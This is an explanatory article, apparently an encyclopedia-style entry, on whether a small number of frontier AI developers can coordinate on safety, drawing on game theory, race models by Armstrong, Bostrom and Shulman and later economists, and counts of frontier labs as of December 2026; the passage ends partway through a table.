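# The number of AI developers and their ability to coordinate

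## What does it mean to say that a few AI developers could coordinate?

Coordination among AI developers means that the organisations that train advanced AI models follow a shared rule or limit that each has some reason to break on its own. The rule might cap the computing power used to train any one model, or halt the training of more capable models for six months. A company that tests its own products more carefully is not coordinating, because its decision binds nobody else. Coordination matters to people who worry about developers racing each other. A developer that spends time on safety may fall behind a rival that does not, and if all developers reason this way, they will build the most capable models with fewer precautions than any of them wanted. The field uses "the frontier" to refer to both these models and their developers.

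Very few companies build frontier models, and many writers on AI strategy have found this reassuring because the heads of three or four firms could meet in one room. Much of this thinking goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### The early form of the assumption

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), on machines that far exceed human abilities, describes a "race dynamic", which exists when one project fears that another will overtake it. How bad the race gets depends on, among other things, how close it is, how far the teams share the same aims, and how many teams there are. Bostrom writes that "the greater the number of competing teams, the more dangerous the race becomes", because each team has a smaller chance of coming first and so is more willing to take risks. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already worked out this reasoning in a formal model. Bostrom adds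 that it would help if teams merged into a smaller number of coalitions.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argues that the larger the pool of developers, "the harder it would be for them to all coordinate". If developers publish their code and methods freely, they end up closer together, and more of them are near the front. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes six more months of work. In a tight race, a team that does this work loses its lead to a less careful one, and a large enough pool will probably contain at least one team willing to go ahead without the safeguards. Bostrom later suggests that worldwide coordination may be "more tractable if there are fewer actors".

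### Two claims in one

Bostrom makes a comparative claim, that coordination is easier with fewer developers. In later arguments, this tends to become one of two stronger claims. The sufficiency claim is that if there are few developers, they will be able to coordinate. The necessity claim is that developers can coordinate only if there are few of them. Either claim could be true while the other is false, and different evidence bears on each.

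| | Coordinated | Not coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| **Few** | The United States and the Soviet Union limiting missile defences by treaty in 1972 | The same two countries building up nuclear missiles around 1960 |
| **Many** | Nearly every state phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol | The fishing fleets of many nations depleting the cod of the Grand Banks |

A case in the top right cell counts against sufficiency, and a case in the bottom left cell counts against necessity. Cases in the other two cells are consistent with both claims, so they can't show whether either claim is true.

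Both superpower cases involved two parties, so the number of parties cannot explain why one ended in a treaty and the other in more missiles. Developers respond to the rivals they believe they have, and may therefore race even without a serious competitor. *Superintelligence* gives the example of the Allies, who hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to having one. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the physicist Leo Szilárd and the nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, also describes how fear of a German monopoly drove the refugees on the Manhattan Project, though no desperate race with Germany existed.

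Read strictly, then, both claims are false, since a single counterexample refutes either one. A defender can fairly reply that missiles and refrigerants are not AI. They can add that a small number of companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals, so the Montreal Protocol was partly a case of coordination among a few. They can also fall back on Bostrom's comparative claim that a smaller number makes coordination more likely, other things being equal. No single case refutes that claim. Testing it requires comparing how often small and large groups succeed and asking what else differed between them. A set of developers' coordinability is their readiness to reach a common rule and keep it. The number of developers might affect their coordinability, and the dispute is over how much.

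The number of developers can also differ from the number of authorities over them. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an order could contain many developers.

### The basic games

Game theory makes it clearer why two parties might fail to coordinate where a hundred succeed. In the tables below, two developers, A and B, each choose once whether to be careful or go fast, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

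The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and B is in the same position. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to go fast, which leaves each with 1 when both could have had 3. Talking beforehand does not help, because a developer that has promised to be careful still gains by breaking the promise. For both to be careful, something outside the table has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty or the prospect of dealing with the same rival again.

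This counts against the sufficiency claim, because coordination fails here even with two developers, the smallest number that can have a coordination problem.

Now change one number. Suppose that winning by going fast is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a system built in haste may harm its maker along with everybody else. The result is a stag hunt, which takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone:

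| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A goes fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to be careful if B is careful (3 against 2), but still prefers to go fast if B goes fast (1 against 0). There are two equilibria, one with both careful and one with both fast, and both developers prefer the careful one. The threat to it is fear that the other developer will go fast, because a developer that trusts the other to be careful gains nothing by going fast itself. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from being careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from going fast. Being careful is therefore the better bet when *p* is above one half.

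Suppose the stag hunt has many developers, and a single one going fast spoils the careful outcome for everyone. Universal care is still an equilibrium, because no developer gains by being the only one to go fast. A large number therefore does not rule out coordination, and the necessity claim fails in this game. But each developer now has to trust all the others. If A gives each rival an independent 90 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all of them are careful is 53 per cent with six rivals and 48 per cent with seven, so going fast becomes the better bet at seven. This is a simple illustration of Bostrom's comparative claim. It depends heavily on the assumption that the developers' choices are independent, though, and an agreement is meant to link those choices.

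AI developers may be in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes from a 2015 online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes objections from the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who doubted that safety and capability trade off as neatly as in the race model. If customers reward the more trustworthy company, being careful may be the best choice whatever the rival does, and then there is nothing to coordinate. Watching developers move fast does not show which game they are in, because "both fast" is an equilibrium of both games. Nor does it show that speed is the best move for any of them. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a tournament where people may be playing chess as hard as they can when all the prizes are for checkers.

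### How many developers are there?

In December 2026 the answer runs from one to about ten, and higher still on looser definitions.

| Basis of the count | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the top-scoring public model | 1 | Anthropic |
| Developers at or near the top this autumn | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Countries at the frontier | 1 | United States |
| Countries within about three months of it | 2 | United States, China |
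| Developers within a year of it | about 10 | Those three, Moonshot, Amazon, Z.ai and several others |

The first two rows rest mainly on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests of AI models into a single scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that in late October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The number of firms with the top score had fallen from two to one, but the firms worth including in talks had not changed. Small gaps on the index correspond to short lags. Epoch AI put the average gap between the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) and the best closed ones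 at 8 points, or four months, in the first part of 2026. At that rate, Google's 3-point gap in October put it about six weeks behind.

The field looks narrower when counted by country. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has also received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 per cent. This concentration is one reason to look at chips as a chokepoint, an input through which a few suppliers could constrain many developers. But Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, reports 50 models from the United States and 30 from China. The small number of countries makes coordination easier only if each government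 can bind the companies inside it.

The newest figures on the followers come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), which measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since.

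The estimated lags also depend on the method. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) points out that because developers release models in steps, an analyst must match a follower to the next leading model above or below its score, or fit smooth lines through both groups. Raschka matches upwards, which tends to understate the lag, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag also varies by skill. Mantell and Stewart report that on cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, roughly matched the closed leaders of six to seven months earlier. Brundage complained in 2015 that "AI" was too coarse a unit for thinking about collaboration. The lags support his view, because the developers close behind the leaders would be different for a rule about hacking ability than for a rule about general ability.

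The figure of about ten developers within a year is an estimate. The measurements above cover six, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba probably belong with them. It is in the same range as another count, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, of companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. There were 12. (A framework of this kind is a company's own plan for managing the risks of its models, so 12 of them do not amount to coordination.)

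Some writers use a much broader count. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) includes universities, nations and open-source communities as well as companies. It calls the number of actors "large and growing" and lists this among five conditions that make AI harder to govern than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons were. Most of those actors could not train a frontier model, though many could run or modify an open-weight one that is three months old. The broad count therefore suits a rule about how people use and alter models, but is much too broad for a rule about who trains the next one.

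For a pause, a more definite test is to count every developer that would catch up before the pause ended. On Raschka's figures, nobody else would catch up if the three leaders stopped for two months. But if they stopped for six, the time spent on safety work in Bostrom's example, the makers of Kimi and Ergo would both catch up, provided they kept up their present speed, and an agreement among three American companies would no longer be enough.

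That proviso may not hold. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that for pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress so that safety work can keep up, the present gap matters less than how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Some of China's capability is homegrown, and some comes from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). To the extent that Chinese developers depend on American models, they might catch up with the paused American models and then have little left to copy, so a small group of American companies could pause for longer than the 93 days suggest. If Chinese developers' progress is mostly their own, a pause of any length would have to include them.

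## Why would even two developers cut back on safety?

The formal model behind Bostrom's race dynamic comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). By November 2026, competitive underinvestment in safety was well enough known that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) listed it among the subject's "familiar mechanisms." The original model is still useful because it is simple enough to show how much of the danger comes from the number of teams and how much from other factors.

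### A race with one prize

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | the number of teams |
| *c* | a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ |
| μ | the highest possible capability |
| *s* | the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| *e* | enmity: how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead of itself, from 0 to 1 |

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

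Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so μ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. At μ = 1, the weakest possible team ties with the strongest if the weakest takes no precautions and the strongest takes them all. At μ = 5, dropping every precaution makes up for only a fifth of the range in ability.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not which route would lead to powerful AI. Take two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, both starting at complete safety. Each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut. Once both have done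 so, their chances are even again, the risk of disaster is 10 per cent, and either team can still raise its expected payoff by cutting a little more.

The trimming stops when a further small cut, ε, costs a team as much as it brings in. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, because the winner gets *s* on average and a loser gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Against this, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work, which costs it ε/*n*. Setting *se*/μ equal to 1/*n* gives

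*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety, if the formula comes out above 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50 per cent risk of disaster. Five teams settle at 0.2 and run a risk of 80 per cent. The two teams each expect a payoff of 0.25, half of what they would get if both stayed at complete safety. They are in a prisoner's dilemma with a sliding scale in place of two choices.

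The number of teams affects the risk here only through the product *e* × *n*. Four teams at enmity 0.5 run the same 50 per cent risk as two teams at enmity 1, and two teams at enmity 0.5 run no risk. Halving enmity therefore lowers the risk as much as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They also recommend mergers, which reduce *n*.

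### What the teams know about each other

Now let each team know its own capability but not its rivals'. In equilibrium a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. The most capable team still always wins. For low μ, the chance of disaster is

1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

and once μ exceeds *en* − *e* + 1, it is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ).

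If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader picks safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and its payoff from winning would also be just below *s* − Δ. It gets (1 − *e*)*s* by staying behind, which it prefers as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is no greater than *e*. For higher μ, the chance is that expression plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ).

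The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams and then for five.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% → 80% | 67% → 83% | 67% → 83% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% → 60% | 56% → 72% | 42% → 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 5 | 0% → 0% | 3.0% → 1.3% | 9.7% → 22% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team in that position has to treat itself as average, so it has a fair chance of winning, which every cut in safety puts at risk. A team that knows it is weak will seldom win, so it has little to lose by being reckless. When capabilities are public, two closely matched teams can see that a small cut in safety would decide the race.

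Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on μ and *e*. As μ grows, the danger under private information shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ, because a risky winner appears only if all *n* teams are weak. Under public information, the danger shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ, because a risky winner can appear whenever the top two teams are close in capability. When μ and *e* are both low, however, private information is more dangerous, as the middle row shows.

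The bottom row also shows an exception that Armstrong and colleagues found to their rule that more teams raise the risk. With private information and high μ, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. With two teams, a team cuts back on safety if its capability is below 1.5 out of 5, and both teams fall below that threshold 9 per cent of the time. With five teams, fiercer competition raises the threshold to 3, but all five fall below it only 7.8 per cent of the time. When they do, the best team is usually close to the threshold and so is fairly careful. At this level of enmity, extra teams start to lower the risk at a μ of about 3.8, where the risk is already down to 5 per cent. Extra teams therefore help only when the race is already fairly safe and the teams can't see each other's strength.

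Frontier developers today are somewhere between the private and public cases, since they publish test scores but keep some models private. The public formula can still be roughly applied to them. If complete safety takes six months of extra work, as in Bostrom's example, a six-week lead is a Δ of about a quarter. The leader would then do about a quarter of the safety work at full enmity, and about half at enmity 0.5. For an exact tie, like the one between Anthropic and OpenAI on Epoch AI's index in October, the formula predicts no precautions. Neither company has dropped all precautions, so the model is too extreme in some respect. The abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), makes its advice conditional on the results holding up in "more realistic models and analysis".

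### Luck, losers and the size of the prize

One possible reason is the model's rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with a lottery in a race between two states. A higher score improves a state's chances by an amount that depends on the race's "decisiveness", *m*. At *m* = 0, each state has an equal chance of winning whatever its score. At *m* = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, and as *m* grows without limit, the race approaches the original model. Luck makes the race safer because cutting corners improves a state's chances less when the result is partly random.

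It also changes the finding about information. Ignorance remains the safest condition, but public information is more dangerous than private only in highly decisive races. In an example with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, the switch comes at *m* = 6, below which the benefit of discovering that a rival is far behind outweighs the harm of discovering that it is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, the US Air Force privately believed that it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows how a state reacts when it wrongly thinks it is losing, but it is weak evidence of how states treat precautions on a new weapon, because the race was largely to build more of an existing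 one.

Another simplification, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, makes the original model too optimistic. A real runner-up may also be testing dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the risk depend on the loser's precautions as well. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. By their formula, if two states know nothing of their capabilities, with μ = 1, full enmity and no luck, the risk rises from 50 per cent to 75 per cent when the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally.

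*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give a share of any enormous profits to good causes. Part of the prize then goes to the same place whoever wins, so the teams have less to fight over, and the pledge works like a cut in enmity. In the paper's main example, with two firms, enmity of 0.5 and μ of 2, public information produces a 23 per cent risk of disaster, and pledging the entire windfall removes that risk. Both firms are better off, provided they think the donation is no more than about 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. The pledge must still hold after one firm has won, when that firm may be powerful enough to ignore it.

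Enmity also falls if the teams fear disaster more, even if they like each other no better. Armstrong and colleagues cap *e* at 1, so a disaster is never better than a rival's victory, but they leave open how much worse it is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models that harm separately. Two states compete for a winner's advantage *W*, between 0 and 1, and each loses *C* in a catastrophe, measured in multiples of what a safe win is worth. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, enmity is then *W*/(1 + *C*). If the winner takes everything but a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, *e* is only 0.1. For two teams with public information and μ = 1, the risk then drops from 67 per cent to about 10 per cent.

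Roussel and colleagues give each state only two options, pausing with complete safety or racing with a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI if it wins. For evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply that both states race if *C* is below about 1.6, and that each pauses whatever the other does if *C* is above about 8.9. In between, they face a stag hunt. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how bad they think a catastrophe would be, the more fearful state still cuts back on safety in response to a careless rival.

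### A lone developer, and a race with more than one move

In the original model, safety's only drawback is lost speed, which doesn't matter to a team without rivals. Such a team chooses *s* = 1 and runs no risk, so the model assumes that all of the danger comes from competition. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, both the leader and the runner-up earn profits as they develop AI, and every advance by the leader adds to the risk of a disaster that would end everyone's profits. Even a monopolist keeps developing until the added risk outweighs the added profit. Two competing firms go at least that far and may go further. Competition can therefore worsen a danger that already exists without it, and having only one developer doesn't guarantee safety, even if that developer looks cautious.

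Fudenberg and Koh also point out that in the original model the teams choose once and can't respond to one another. Over time, a developer could slow down after seeing its rival do so, and learning promptly that a rival has stopped can help both hold back. Being able to act over time also gives a trailing developer a reason to wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile holds off on using it unless it catches up with the leader.

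In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a race game in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5 and paid more immediately. Unsafe steps raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent had no detectable effect on how often people chose the unsafe step, and neither did their general willingness to take risks. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one.

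Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, which fits the public-information case, where the runner-up's safety level is lower than the leader's. This part of the evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the experimenters had not planned to test for it. More importantly, an unsafe player in the experiment endangered only itself, whereas a catastrophe that also hits the rival is central to the theory.

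### Deploying at an expected loss

In the models described so far, a developer that cuts corners expects to gain from it. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) describes two rivals that deploy even though each expects to lose. Tan starts with a puzzle from finance. Investors who face great uncertainty should usually wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work people can.

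Tan's leader pays a cost *I* to deploy an AGI worth *V*. With probability π it is safe, and with probability 1 − π it causes a global ruin that costs each side *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*

Ruin appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/π, however large *D* is. But deploying has positive expected value only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

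If *I* = 1, π = 0.5, *D* = 10 and *V* = 6, the leader expects −3 and the follower −5, so a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy does better by deploying first. With these values the region runs from 2 to 12, and if ruin is ten times worse, it runs from 2 to 102. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would not slow the race just by making both sides more afraid.

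Greater fear of ruin can even speed up the race if each side trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks it has a 0.6 chance of building a safe AGI and its rival has a 0.5 chance. Leading then wins the prize and also lowers the chance of ruin. With *D* at 10, the reduction in risk alone covers the cost of deployment, and the lower threshold falls from 2 to zero. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

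The number of rivals also matters little in this model. Two players are enough to produce the result, so cutting a field of ten to two would not undo it. Tan expects the ruin term to cancel between any two players in a larger race as well, but leaves a full treatment of larger races for later. Tan looks for a remedy in the payoffs. A penalty that falls only on the deployer does not cancel, but it would have to be twice *D* to raise the deployer's threshold to the one that is best for both sides together, and Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum. Sharing the prize is more practical, because the incentive to deploy first disappears as the follower's share approaches one half.

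Tan and Roussel and colleagues disagree about the effect of fear because they compare racing with different alternatives. Tan compares it with being the follower while the rival deploys, which leaves the risk of ruin unchanged. Roussel and colleagues also allow both states to pause, and a worse catastrophe gives them a stronger reason to do so. In the numerical example, each state gets 0 if neither deploys, which is better than −3. A state that expected its rival to wait would therefore wait too, everywhere in the suicide region. This makes the region another stag hunt, and Tan's claim that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work depends on each state expecting the other to deploy.

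## Does each added developer raise the risk?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, adding teams nearly always increases the danger. Three newer models by economists give different answers. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that the risk peaks with two developers and falls as more join. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the risk rises with the number of firms. Li Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that it rises, but describes a condition under which the number of developers makes no difference. The answers differ because the models rest on different assumptions about how a disaster starts and whether a new developer brings its own resources or takes them from the others.

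### One threshold for everybody

Polborn begins with the atomic bomb. In 1942 some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on earth. Whether this would happen depended on physics, which was the same for every country, so if one bomb of a given size didn't start the reaction, a second bomb of that size wouldn't either.

The model treats AI in the same way. Each of *N* developers chooses how powerful to make its AI, for instance by deciding how much the AI may do on its own. Above some unknown level of power, an AI causes a catastrophe for everybody, so the chance of catastrophe depends only on the most powerful AI that anyone builds. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize. A developer whose AI has power *x* wins with probability *x*ᵅ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all developers. The exponent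 α measures how strongly power affects the chance of winning. At α = 0, every developer is equally likely to win. With two developers and α = 30, the one whose AI is 1 per cent more powerful wins 57 per cent of the time.

A catastrophe is worth −1 to every developer, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and winning is worth *v*, the prize value. A developer with a *v* of 0.1 would choose a gamble on victory over a safe defeat only if the chance of catastrophe was at most 1 in 11. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any risk of ending humanity, which amounts to a *v* of zero. He later settled on a risk limit of about three in a million.

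A developer whose AI is weaker than the strongest one can make it more powerful without raising anyone's risk, and doing so improves the developer's chance of winning. So every developer ends up at the same level of power. They stop when the developer that most wants to win won't go further, because by then the others won't either. The least careful developer therefore sets the risk for all of them.

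If all *N* developers have equally powerful AIs and one makes its AI 1 per cent more powerful, its chance of winning rises by about α(*N* − 1)/*N*² percentage points. At α = 30, that is 7.5 points with two developers, 4.8 with five and 2.7 with ten, because a small step is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field. The step also raises the chance of a catastrophe, in which the developer loses its life and its expected winnings, worth 1 + *v*/*N* in total. When *v* is 0.1, this loss hardly changes, from 1.05 with two developers to 1.01 with ten. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". In Armstrong and colleagues' race, by contrast, a team's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins, so each team has less to lose from carelessness as more teams join.

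If the risk rises in proportion to power, balancing the two effects gives a chance of catastrophe of

1 / [1 + *N*²(1 + *v*/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)α*v*)]

With *v* = 0.1 and α = 30, the fraction inside the brackets is 4 × 1.05 / 3, or 1.4, for two developers. The risk is then 1/2.4, or 42 per cent. It falls to 32 per cent for five developers and 21 per cent for ten.

These figures overstate how much extra developers reduce the risk. The formula ensures only that no developer gains from a *small* increase in power, and with more than two developers, a large increase can benefit a developer even when a small one does not. In the ten-developer case, where the formula gives a risk of 21 per cent, a developer that made its AI 10 per cent more powerful would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 per cent, while the risk of catastrophe would rise only to 23 per cent. The developer would gain from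 this change, so 21 per cent is not an equilibrium. Polborn also states a stricter condition, under which no developer gains from an increase of any size. Applied to the same example, it gives a risk of about 42 per cent for two developers, 38 for five and 34 for ten. Two is still the worst number, but going from two to ten removes only 8 points of risk instead of 21. The responsiveness of the contest matters far more than the number of developers. At α = 3, two developers run a risk of just under 7 per cent.

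Polborn's result requires that no developer's prize value, *v*, be above 1. A developer with a *v* of exactly 1 is indifferent between surviving without the prize and tossing a coin between victory and catastrophe, and Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that coin toss. When *v* is above 1, the expected winnings that a developer loses in a catastrophe start to matter. Those winnings shrink as the field grows, so each developer has less to lose. By the formula, three developers are worse than two if *v* is above 1, but four are worse than three only if *v* is above 5.

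It is less clear whether real newcomers would lower the risk, because the calculation holds the keenest developer's prize value constant as the field grows. If one of five developers had a *v* of 0.3 and the other four stayed at 0.1, the stricter condition would put the risk at about 62 per cent, well above the 42 per cent for two. Bostrom saw this danger in large pools of developers. Polborn's model therefore supports the narrower claim that adding developers no keener than the existing ones does not raise the risk.

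The figures also describe the best available equilibrium. Maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, because a developer that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning and makes nobody safer. Polborn follows the economist Jack Hirshleifer in expecting players of such games to find the best equilibrium, and shows that they would if they moved one after another. But the game is still a stag hunt with many developers, in which each has reason to hold back only if it trusts the others to do the same. The falling risk figures leave out the difficulty of trusting a larger group.

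### Dividing a fixed pool

In Polborn's model, developers can make an AI more powerful without using any resources. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm has limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm, regardless of which one built the AGI that caused it.

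When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. In an example with invented shares, two firms with 50 units each might spend half on speed, leaving each with 25 for safety. If five firms had 20 units each and spent three quarters on speed, the industry's spending on speed would rise from 50 units to 75, leaving each firm with 5 for safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom.

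As the number of firms grows, the market may pass a critical size at which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, even for the firm that gets there. The firms race anyway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and doom is worth −10 to every firm. If few firms are racing and the risk of doom is 40 per cent, the winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If more firms push the risk up to 60 per cent, the winner can expect −2. A firm that drops out can still expect 0.6 × −10, or −6, when a rival reaches AGI, so it would rather be the winner. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

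This is close to Tan's suicide region, but Tan takes the chance of a safe AGI as given. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the firms' choices determine that chance, so the number of firms can determine whether a race falls in the region.

When every firm gets more resources, such as additional chips, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on risk also depends on the critical size. With few firms, extra resources lower the risk of doom because firms can increase both safety and speed. Above the critical size, extra resources raise the risk. Impatience is a likely reason for the difference. When AGI is worth having, firms lose out by waiting, and a well-funded firm that expects to get there soon anyway has room to be careful. When firms expect AGI to harm whichever of them wins, they all benefit from delay, so each puts less into speed. Extra resources weaken that restraint because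 they bring AGI closer whatever any one firm does.

A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated market and help in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. But even in this model, the effect of an extra developer depends on its goals. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could improve the outcome, both by offering a safer route to AGI and by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

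In this model, adding firms makes the race worse and also makes an agreement to limit it more valuable. If every firm expects AGI built under racing conditions to leave it worse off, all of them would gain from a limit that bound them all, though each would still race without one. Bueno de Mesquita similarly suggests that AI companies may ask for regulation because a shared constraint would relieve the pressure on each of them. The model can't show whether firms could reach such an agreement, because its firms decide only once and never respond to each other, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

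### A newcomer with its own computing power

Gan studies a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A new lab brings its own computing power, as much as each existing lab has, so the others' supply doesn't shrink.

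Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability. Gan therefore asks how much danger one more month of delay would remove, and calls this the value of a month. The unit is cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole period. A value of 1 per cent means that another month takes 0.01 off the total. A lab accepts the month only if its value reaches a "hurdle", which for *N* racing labs is

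*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

| Symbol | Meaning | Value with three labs |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later | 0.25% |
| κ | contest sensitivity: how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of the prize | 0.075 |
| π | the commercial prize as a share of everything the labs have at stake | 0.5 |

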